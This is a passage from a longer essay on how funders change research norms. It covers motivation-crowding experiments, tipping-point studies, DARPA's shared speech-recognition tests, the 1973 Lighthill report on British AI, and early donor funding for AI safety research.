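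In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan published a larger meta-analysis, of 128 studies, which found that tangible rewards reduced intrinsic motivation when people had to do the task to get them, while unexpected rewards and praise did not. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed, and Ryan and colleagues say that the reanalysis uncovered wrong numbers and misclassified experiments in the opposing work. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied with another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001). They found that rewards reduced motivation on interesting tasks when the rewards were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. When the reward depended on how well people did, their motivation rose or matched that of people who had received nothing. On dull tasks, rewards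 increased the time people later chose to spend on them.

Both camps therefore expect some harm when a funder pays people simply for doing work they already enjoy. They disagree mainly about whether tying the payment to quality prevents that harm. The dispute has not ended. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* (2022) describes two opposing accounts, each supported by experiments.

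Payment can crowd out motivation only in people who already have some. A grant programme for safety research therefore risks weakening the commitment of people who already did such work in their spare time, but there is little such risk with researchers who would never have done it. The evidence also gives little reason to worry about paying researchers to document a model's failures if they find that work tedious. A fee for each safety paper looks riskier than a long grant with few conditions, because the grant is more like Deci's payments for turning up.

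Experiments on whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation are only a distant analogy for funding AI research. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a 2013 review, notes that nearly all of them used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children. AI researchers already draw salaries, and a grant can supply computing they could not work without. One experiment comes closer to norms because it concerned helping, which people do partly because they think they should. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave some toddlers of about 20 months a toy for helping an adult, praised others, and gave a third group no response. The toddlers who had received a toy later helped less than those in either of the other groups.

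### A minority that does not give way

A funder can also pay part of a field and hope the rest will follow. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority has to be before everyone else joins it. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both players earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Nobody knew who their partner was. Each group soon settled on a single name.

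At that point, confederates of the experimenters began entering a different name every time. In the five groups where they made up less than 25% of the members, only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other participants adopted it. The largest minority to fail to change its group's choice was 21% of the group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

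A simple model explains how a quarter of a group can change the name the rest use. Each participant remembers about 12 recent encounters and uses the name that came up most often. The chance that the new name appears in at least seven of a person's last 12 encounters is about 1.4% if a quarter of partners use it, and about 0.005% if a tenth do. The first few people to switch make the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch. If the minority is too small, people who switch meet so many users of the old name that they switch back before others join them. In simulations with large populations, the threshold was about 24% of the group.

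The 25% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and Centola and colleagues did not expect it to apply everywhere. If people remember 100 encounters, the model requires a minority of about 40%. When people value the new convention twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. A minority can also succeed when people prefer the old convention two to one, but it has to be larger.

A research field differs from this game in ways that mostly make change harder. The players had no reason to care which name won, while researchers believe certain methods are right and have spent years on them. Players earned money only by matching a partner, but a researcher can build a career on disagreeing with everyone. The players also met at random, whereas AI safety researchers have their own workshops and funders and could make up a quarter of the field while seldom meeting the rest. The experiment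 applies best to practices that are more useful when others use them too, such as a common format for reporting test results.

Participants could not tell confederates from anyone else. This anonymity matters especially for a funder, because researchers usually know who pays whom and may discount a funded colleague's enthusiasm. The confederates persisted because the experimenters had told them to, much as grantees may persist while a grant lasts. The experiment does not show what happens if such a minority stops before the others have switched. The norm that changed was also only descriptive, since no player had reason to think it wrong to call a face by another name.

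### An illustration with 100 researchers

The following example combines payment with colleagues' approval. Its numbers are invented, not estimates of what it costs to move scientists between topics.

A funder wants 100 researchers to run a safety test on every model they publish, and offers a payment, *p*, of $30,000 a year to each one who does. Running the test takes time and delays papers, a loss that a researcher values at *c* dollars a year. Some researchers also have an outside option, *o*, which is money they can get from another funder only if they don't run the test. Once at least 50 researchers run the test, colleagues begin to think better of those who do, and each researcher values this approval, *a*, at $20,000 a year. With fewer than 50, *a* is zero. A researcher runs the test when *p* + *a* is at least *c* + *o*.

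| Number of researchers | Cost of the test (*c*) | Outside option (*o*) | Needed to change (*c* + *o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 35 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| 25 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| 20 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The payment alone is enough for the 55 researchers who need $15,000 or less. Because 55 is more than half the field, approval starts to count, and running the test is now worth $50,000. This brings in the 25 who need $35,000, for a total of 80. When the funder stops paying, only the $20,000 of approval remains. Those 25 go back to the other funder, but the first 55 keep running the test. They are still more than half the field, so approval continues and the practice survives.

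Small changes to the numbers can reverse this ending:

| Version of the example | Running the test on payment alone | After approval can count | After payment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 80 | 55 |
| Payment of $14,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Payment of $15,000 | 55 | 80 | 55 |
| Payment of $40,000 | 80 | 80 | 55 |
| Approval worth only $10,000 | 55 | 80 | 0 |
| Original, but the 35 researchers gain a $10,000 outside option when payment ends | 55 | 80 | 0 |

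In this example, the practice outlasts the payment only if approval alone keeps at least 50 researchers running the test. Raising the payment from $14,000 to $15,000 is decisive, but raising it further has no lasting benefit. The funder also can't tell whether the practice will last by counting participants, because 80 researchers run the test during the payments whether approval is worth $20,000 or $10,000. Payment might also lower the value of approval if colleagues assume that anyone who runs the test does it for the money.

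A trusted announcement could replace payment here. If it convinced researchers, wrongly, that most of the field already ran the test, 55 would start running it for the approval alone, and the belief would become true. If approval were worth only $10,000, just 20 would start, and the others would soon see that the announcement was false.

Experience can also help a practice outlast its funding. Suppose approval is worth $10,000, but three years of paid practice cut the cost of the test from $15,000 to $10,000 for the 35 researchers with no outside option. Those 35 and the 20 with the lowest costs would then keep running the test after the money ended. They would do so because it was cheap enough and their colleagues expected it, even if none of them had become convinced that it makes AI safer. A practice can therefore survive its funder without what Kelman called internalisation.

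## DARPA's shared tests for speech and language research

In the mid-1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began requiring the speech-recognition groups it funded to work on the same task with the same data and to take part in regular tests, in which a neutral government body compared their results. This requirement was unusual, and many researchers disliked it at first. By 2010, working this way had become the norm among speech and language researchers, even when no funder required it.

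### Why DARPA wanted measurable results

The condition was a response to an attack that had damaged the field almost twenty years earlier. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired ALPAC, a National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation. Its 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation, as Mark Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of a speech recognition pioneer. The committee recommended basic research on language and computers instead.

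In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce criticized speech recognition research. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and built elaborate systems without learning anything certain from them. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which takes its title from Pierce's letter, reports that Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech recognition research for several years.

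Most other American groups left the field or retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from a single speaker. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was an exception, and started work on general dictation in 1972. Pierce had both technical standing and influence over budgets, so we can't tell from the collapse which of the two caused it. But Jelinek, whose employer was willing to pay for the work, went ahead despite Pierce's arguments.

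DARPA also had its own reasons to want numerical measures of results. Since the 1960s it had given a few AI laboratories large grants with few conditions, and its programme managers, the officials who choose and oversee projects, often lacked the expertise to judge the results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history commissioned by DARPA, in which a manager would watch the speaker for nervousness and the other grantees for signs of boredom. The grantees kept to a "code of silence" and avoided embarrassing one another in front of him.

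Researchers also had to show that their work had military relevance, a subject they knew almost nothing about. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading grantee at Stanford, recalled that DARPA officials found the researchers' attempts ridiculous and wrote the passages on military relevance themselves. By his account, the requirement changed neither what researchers wrote nor what they thought.

### One round of testing

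Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with proposing competitive tests in 1985, when he had only a small budget. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, took up the idea and organised the first competition in 1987. Liberman names only Wayne and dates Wayne's programme to 1986.

Wayne's DARPA programme made whole research groups compete, and the National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) refereed. Liberman calls this the common task method and, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), credits DARPA with inventing it. But his obituary of Jelinek describes the IBM group comparing algorithms on fixed data before DARPA did. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) traces benchmarks, as such tests are now usually called, to the late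 1950s.

A round of testing had five steps:

1. DARPA chose a problem and cut it down to a task that teams could attempt and measure, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. Every team received the same training data, which for speech meant recordings with correct transcripts, and used it to build a system.
3. The referee kept back other recordings as a test set. The teams ran their systems on these without seeing the correct transcripts.
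4. The referee compared each system's output with the correct transcripts and scored it by a formula that everyone knew in advance.
5. The teams met at a workshop, compared scores and explained their methods, so that the losers could learn from the winner before the next round.

Under Sears's plan, the winner would also get the grant.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

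word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of substitutions, where the system gives the wrong word. *D* is the number of deletions, where it leaves a word out, and *I* is the number of insertions, where it adds one. *N* is the number of words the speaker actually said. Suppose a speaker asks about ships and a system makes one error of each kind:

| Speaker | show | me | every | ship | that | left | | port | on | Friday | morning |
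|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | show | | every | sheep | that | left | the | port | on | Friday | morning |
| Error | | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | | | | |

The speaker said ten words, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The formula weights every word equally. A system that wrote "no" instead of "every" and got the rest right would score 10%, a much better result, even though it would have reversed the request. Researchers knew at the time that the measure ignored meaning and idiom. It appealed to DARPA because an official who understood nothing about speech could still see which system had made fewer mistakes.

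The first competition had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University used rules that people had written. BBN Technologies, a research company, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings and picks the words most likely to have produced the sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's. BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach beat the rules decisively. Koch and Peterson argue that these results made the tests more than a way for a funder to coerce researchers, because they settled a dispute that years of argument had left open.

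### From complaint to habit

Much of what we know about the researchers' reactions comes from Liberman and Kenneth Church, who both took part in these events on the winning side. Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which began in 1992 with a DARPA grant and distributes data for such tests. He describes Church as one of the heroes of the campaign for statistical methods in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Both men have reason to remember the tests as a success, and researchers who left the field to avoid the tests are less likely to have written its history.

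Researchers said the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, as Liberman reports, and critics called the contests "bake-offs". Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought the project was hopeless and doubted that measuring it would change that. But money was scarce, and Koch and Peterson think this helped DARPA get researchers' cooperation. Researchers had few other funders to turn to, so they could complain about the tests and still take part. At this stage their participation looks like what Kelman called compliance.

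Researchers soon went further than DARPA had asked. Liberman has said in talks that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. They could see right away from the score whether a change had helped. He has also said that many groups joined without funding because they wanted to belong to the community that had grown up around the tests.

Wayne's manner may have helped. Church remembers him as an unassuming man who asked everyone's opinion and so knew before anyone else which proposals would succeed. Church compares a programme manager to an estate agent, who has to find buyers as well as sellers. Researchers had plenty of work to offer, but Wayne also had to convince government agencies that they needed it, and a chart of falling error rates made that easier.

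Researchers' beliefs also changed, although the best evidence is about statistical methods, not the tests. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore says he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later, he began to meet Jelinek often at DARPA meetings and Association for Computational Linguistics events. He says that he and much of the field gradually came to appreciate the statistical approach.

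Church had also changed his mind. As a student at MIT in the late 1970s, he dismissed Liberman's suggestion to add probabilities to his grammar, but in the 1980s he campaigned for statistical methods. He probably changed his mind before DARPA's tests began, so they may have had little to do with it. The field followed in the 1990s. Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that the association's conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones ten years later.

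Moore's recollection suggests that a funder can change researchers' minds by creating a setting in which they can convince one another. He rejected Jelinek's idea after one talk, but accepted it after years of contact with Jelinek and others at meetings, some of which DARPA had organised. DARPA's officials did not have to convince him themselves that statistics worked, so they largely avoided the resistance that outside critics meet. Moore doesn't say whether the scores or the conversations mattered more.

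Some speech researchers still doubted that steadily lowering the error rate would be enough. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson (1995) introduced two papers which held that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people and that small improvements would close the gap. He disagreed, arguing that machines were much further behind and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. By 2010, Liberman could answer that many small improvements had made speech recognition workable for many uses without a major breakthrough. This did not show that small improvements would ever match human performance, which Levinson had doubted.

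### How the tests spread, and what they crowded out

Koch and Peterson trace how the method spread. They used interviews with 45 people and archives, and counted the papers on five AI approaches among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018. Competitions moved from speech and language to information retrieval and computer vision. In 1993 researchers at Bell Laboratories turned a NIST dataset into MNIST, which became one of the best-known tests in machine learning. Conferences began to hold contests without DARPA or NIST, and companies began to sponsor them. Eventually a paper usually needed "state-of-the-art" results, meaning the best score on some benchmark, to get into a leading machine-learning conference.

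They argue that this narrowed the field. If the best score is what counts, the safest way to publish is to improve the leading method slightly, while a researcher who starts on something new may spend years with worse scores. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label pictures from the ImageNet dataset, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its competitors'. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then multiplied. The number of papers on other approaches did not fall, but their share shrank because the field was growing rapidly.

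Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because they had been in use for 25 years by then. Koch and Peterson themselves note that decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks each had supporters during that time. They think reviewers and theorists then still cared about other qualities, such as simplicity or needing little data, and no method could win just by getting bigger. That changed when graphics processors and huge datasets let neural networks improve reliably with size. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls the relationship a symbiosis: benchmarks rewarded the accuracy that deep learning supplied, and deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge work in any other way. The publication counts also begin in 1993, six years after the first competition, so they can't show how varied research was before that competition.

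Defenders of the tests point out that they helped unfashionable methods win. This weakened the existing orthodoxy, although the tests later strengthened another. Few linguists supported hidden Markov models until 1987. Neural networks were out of favour in the 2000s, and Church and Liberman mention that some colleagues suggested the field was slow to see their merits because it had no way to check them. They add that shared benchmarks have helped neural networks. A committee of senior researchers might well have turned down both methods.

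The tests also let newcomers compete. A group with no reputation could take a ready-made task and dataset and show that its system was better, which Liberman counts among the method's main advantages. He also credits the tests with proving gradual progress, which justified decades of steady funding before the technology had a hugely successful product. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the ethical case against benchmarks, including the advantage they give large technology companies, but still treats their success in driving progress as undeniable. The argument about newcomers has weakened since the 1990s. A student with an ordinary computer can still compete on MNIST, but few people outside large companies can pay for the data and computing needed for today's best scores.

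### Why the norm outlived the requirement

DARPA kept paying for decades and extended shared testing to summarisation, machine translation and other problems, so speech researchers never faced a single point at which they had to decide whether to continue without it. Better evidence of whether researchers would use shared tests without being required to comes from people the requirement never covered, such as groups that joined without funding, organisers of independent contests, and companies that now spend far more on AI than DARPA did. Their reasons probably included low cost, rivalry, publication and the way students learn the field.

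The tests served researchers' rivalry, but rivalry alone did not produce them. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, had disagreed for decades about how to build it. Their field had no agreed way to settle the disagreement, and researchers often demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles they had chosen themselves. Once a shared score existed, anyone who ignored it seemed to have something to hide. A test also becomes more useful as more people take it, so it is the kind of convention that the tipping-point experiments suggest a minority can establish.

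Conference reviewers then came to expect benchmark results, so the pressure came from other researchers and no longer from a DARPA official. This explanation fits the record of the 1990s and 2000s well, but it leaves open why reviewers wanted those results. At least some influential researchers believed in the approach and defended it without pressure from a funder. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting a prize at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, compared deep learning to alchemy because so little theory explained it. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was furious. According to Koch and Peterson, he replied that avoiding methods that work better in practice just because nobody can yet explain them was like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

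Other researchers follow the norm while doubting it, or criticize it openly. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) accuse their fellow computational linguists of a growing obsession with tables of scores. Such criticism has not ended the practice, and a doctoral student who agrees with the critics may still need a good score to graduate.

Training is a weaker explanation for how the norm began, because the people who first complained about the tests and later ran them every hour were already working researchers. Students could have completed the change, since a new generation can finish doctorates and start reviewing papers within ten years. Church and Liberman also report that computational linguistics courses were dropping older topics to make room for current methods, and students who learn only methods that do well on benchmarks have few others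 to use. Lecturers sometimes teach the reasons for the norm as well as the habit. Slides from a University of Pennsylvania linguistics course (2020) retell Pierce's attack and DARPA's answer to it. But slides show only what a lecturer taught, and nobody seems to have compared students who learned to work this way with students who did not.

Low cost explains why small groups joined. Collecting and transcribing speech is expensive, and Jelinek had begun to share such resources in the mid-1980s partly to save his own group money. DARPA helped to pay for this work, and once a dataset existed, even a team without a DARPA grant could use it and compute its score for very little. But low cost doesn't explain why companies kept following the norm once it became very expensive. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning library, told Koch and Peterson that companies had gone from training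 runs costing $1 million to runs costing $100 million, for models perhaps twice as good.

Cost may better explain why the neutral referee was the part of DARPA's method that did not survive. A referee with a secret test set needs staff and a budget, and no single competitor has much reason to pay for one. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers shared them publicly on the internet. Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". Researchers kept the shared data, the fixed metric and the ranking, which helped them to improve their systems and publish, but they often did without the referee. A team that can see the test may, even without meaning to, build a system that does well on those questions and worse on others. In *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, Cheng and colleagues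 (2025) propose adding supervised tests with sealed questions to the open benchmarks, which would bring back much of what the Bureau used to do.

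## The Lighthill report and British AI funding

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, had doubts about AI. It asked James Lighthill, an eminent outsider, for his opinion, whereas DARPA responded to similar doubts about speech research by measuring it. In many accounts, Lighthill's report, published in 1973, caused a slump in British AI that lasted most of a decade.

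### Why the council asked a mathematician

The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC PDP-10, the American computer that most American AI researchers used. According to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, which reprints the report and the replies to it, the council wanted an unbiased view. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for one. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid dynamics. He spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. He presented the report as a lay person's "highly personal view" for other lay people, such as members of the council.

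The council that read Lighthill's report could cut researchers' grants, though Lighthill himself could not. In French and Raven's terms, he had expert power over the council, and the council had reward power over researchers. A British group that lost the council's support had few other places to apply for funding. Its members could emigrate to the United States, where the AI effort was at least twenty times as large as Britain's, according to Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group.

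### Three categories and an explosion

Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for particular purposes, such as reading print or assembling products.
- Category B, building robots, covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Programs that played chess or reasoned about toy blocks belonged here.
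- Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, used programs to test theories about the brain and mind.

He thought that A and C had both disappointed their researchers, but that each had a clear aim and some respectable achievements. He called B a bridge because its supporters justified it by what it could contribute to A and C, and he judged that it was failing. He thought AI was not a single field without it. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with successful work in A moving closer to engineering and successful work in C to psychology and neurobiology.

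His main general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a program has *n* options at each step and a solution takes *r* steps, there are *n* to the power *r* sequences to try. Suppose that a computer can check a million sequences a second:

| Steps | Sequences with 10 options at each step | Time to check them all | Sequences with 2 options at each step |
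|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 8 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 64 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 12 days | 4,096 |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | about 32 years | 32,768 |

With ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast could look only three steps further in the same time. Discarding eight of the ten options at each step helps far more, as in the last column. AI researchers do this with heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh via London, which usually works but is not always the best route.

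Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked. But he saw them as human knowledge about one subject that a programmer had put into the machine, so their success gave him no hope for a general-purpose program. The strongest counterexample was Terry Winograd's program, which could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill praised it at length and then argued that the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider subject.

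Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children. The published version of his report contained no costed recommendations and left out everything he had written about particular British research.

### Replies to the argument

The council printed four replies with the report. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex who said he was not an expert in AI, gave the fullest defence of category B. He wanted B to stand for basic research and argued that its aim was to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not industry could use them or brains relied on them. He thought most of the new ideas had come from B, including programming languages that researchers in A and C now used. He also thought robots were worth building because a machine with a camera has to interpret shadows and messy images itself. When people type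 input into a computer, they have already done that interpretation without noticing.

Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. Learning how to express and combine good heuristics was one of the goals of the work that Lighthill condemned. Nobody could yet know whether heuristics would cope with very large bodies of knowledge, and Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts on this point almost an act of faith.

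But Sutherland also wrote that much of British AI was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He preferred to give long-term support, and a PDP-10 to work on, to anyone in Britain who could make a real contribution. So a reader could reject Lighthill's case against basic AI and still think the council had little first-class work to fund.

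Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. He thought AI was too mixed a set of activities for a funder to have a coherent policy on it, and that either refusing it support or giving it privileged access to money would be disastrous. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, also agreed with most of the report. He valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, though he wanted more attention to the mind's software than Lighthill did, and he had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research. Reactions to the report therefore did not split neatly between the field and outsiders.

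John McCarthy of Stanford replied in a journal article, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974). He objected that the three categories had no place for what he considered the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving apart from its applications and from brains. He pointed out that a chess player seems to need to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. He also corrected Lighthill for attributing a chess program's skill to the formula that scores positions, as early programmers had. Experiments had since shown that programs usually went wrong because they never examined the right line of play.

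McCarthy also objected to Lighthill's use of automatic landing as evidence that conventional engineering could outperform AI. He answered that those systems had radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a plane would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

### Replies to Lighthill's standing

In his printed reply, Michie asked whether Lighthill had overcome his inexperience, put aside his professional biases and supported his opinions with references, and whether he should have asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. Michie added that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not invited their views. Some of these complaints are about method and would be fair against any author. For example, Lighthill wrote that most researchers confessed to disappointment but did not say which of them had told him so.

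Michie also answered the argument by comparing robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. AI's equivalent theory was still primitive, and Michie thought that researchers themselves should choose which problems to study to develop it.

He did welcome some outside judgement. To counter Sutherland's low opinion of British AI, he recommended an assessment of his group by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute, whom he called an "authoritative outside observer". Nilsson was from outside Edinburgh, but he had written a graduate textbook on AI.

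In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the neuropsychologist Richard Gregory before an invited audience at the Royal Institution in London, for a BBC television programme. The programme's description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, presents him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence. In his plan for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy planned to argue that 25 years was too soon to declare failure, and that dropping AI would mean deciding that intellectual mechanisms were impossible to understand or not worth understanding. The outline also includes a jibe that it might be fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have "a hydrodynamicist analyze AI".

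Those are notes made beforehand, so they do not show what he said on the day. In a letter to the BBC afterwards, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair. His one minor complaint was that the BBC had cut Lighthill's remark that hydrodynamics was also somewhat played out. McCarthy thought the remark would have helped other scientists judge how much weight to give Lighthill's pessimism about AI.

Lighthill might not have been better received if he had spent more time in the laboratories, because in Hornsey's experiments an outside critic's experience mattered less than doubts about the critic's motives. The joke about childbirth probably added to such doubts. A better-argued report might not have persuaded the field either, since stronger arguments did not improve how outside critics were received in a later experiment. Sutherland and McCarthy did at least examine Lighthill's reasoning closely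 before they rejected it.

### What happened to the money and to Edinburgh

Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among the British academic establishment, including the council, that lasted almost a decade. It gives no grant totals, so it does not show how far funding fell. AI research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme began only in September 1982, at a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey programme. This was a large government-backed computing research programme that started in 1983, largely in response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers.

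The effects on people are clearest at Edinburgh. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, quotes a letter that Lighthill wrote to the head of the research council in November 1982. Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He wrote that the atmosphere it created had let the university continue its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines", and Michie had accepted early retirement that year. Lighthill had an interest in saying that his report had done good, but his account suggests that the report shifted power within the university and did not simply close the subject down.

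He also blamed difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. Gregory was already at Bristol when Lighthill drew up his list of people to consult, so the report cannot have caused his departure. Agar also cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that Edinburgh's AI researchers had attracted hostility from other departments. The researchers had talent and publicity, and they taught little while their colleagues had heavy teaching loads.

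In October 1982 Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, a Cambridge mathematician, reviewed British AI and recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Needham had sided with Lighthill in 1973, but he had also warned then against concluding that AI should not be supported, so his 1982 recommendation does not necessarily mean that he had changed his mind.

### How much the report caused

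Agar shows that the Lighthill report was less independent than it looked, because the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on Agar's work, calls it quite a strong steer about what the report was expected to find. The council could then cite a famous mathematician's judgement to support decisions it may already have been leaning towards. The usual story is instead that an independent expert condemned AI and an "AI winter", a long period of reduced funding and interest, followed.

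The council also had contrary advice. In 1972 a panel of computer professionals working for its own computing committee had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. The council thus had expert advice on both sides, which suggests that Lighthill's report was influential partly because the council was ready to act on it. This does not prove that the council would have withheld support without the report.

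Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill once delayed a major paper for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. Someone with that view was likely to doubt research that served neither industry nor biology. His map of the field may have come from Michie, who in an earlier report to the council had drawn two areas of work joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar thinks the resemblance is too close to be coincidence.

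The council's decisions could not directly reduce funding in the United States, where most AI research took place. Any slowdown there needs its own explanation, such as decisions by American military funders or the damage that the ALPAC report had already done to machine translation.

### Beliefs and claims afterwards

The report does not seem to have persuaded its main opponents. McCarthy concluded that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". In May 1973 Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers, and Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. Lighthill did not change his mind either, and claimed in a 1986 magazine interview that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. The council could shrink a field without its researchers' agreement by ending its funding, but establishing a new norm, as DARPA did, required researchers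 to take part.

The strongest sign that the criticism had some effect on researchers comes from McCarthy, a founder of the field. In a part of his review of the report headed "Did We Deserve It?", he complained to his colleagues that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also asked the inventors of general schemes for intelligence to express their hopes "in a more guarded form", because some had published predictions that failed.

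One leading researcher's opinion about what others ought to do is weak evidence that researchers in general became more cautious, because it doesn't show whether they did it. Some caution also came before the report. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that inflated predictions had embarrassed most people in the field, and that some admitted their early ideas about robots had been naive. Others were still telling him that machines might match human intelligence in the 1980s. The Alvey programme's emphasis on stored knowledge resembles his view that programs succeed when they contain detailed knowledge of a subject, but he had described that view as already spreading among AI researchers.

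McCarthy's forecast in the review was fairly guarded. He had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, and he wrote that losing would disappoint him but not greatly surprise him.

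## Donors and governments pay for AI safety research

From 2015, donors who feared advanced AI offered AI researchers new money to study how to make it safe. The first large sum came from Elon Musk, whose warnings about AI some leading researchers dismissed. Researchers could turn these grants down and keep their existing funding, so the donors could reward them but had little power to coerce them. Britain's Science Research Council, by contrast, could take money away from them.

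### How researchers received the warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how people should prepare so that AI far more capable than they are serves their interests. One of his main concerns was an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines builds an even better one, and so on. After the book appeared, Musk, physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also warned about such AI.

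Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was too far off to worry about. Etzioni cited his survey of AI researchers, in which 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself and was still worried. They argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change. They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni responded that he still thought scientists should use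 data to assess such risks. He also apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Conitzer (2016) described how his fellow AI researchers received Bostrom's talk at a conference in Phoenix that year. Some complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Conitzer assumed that most of the community shrugged and went back to work.

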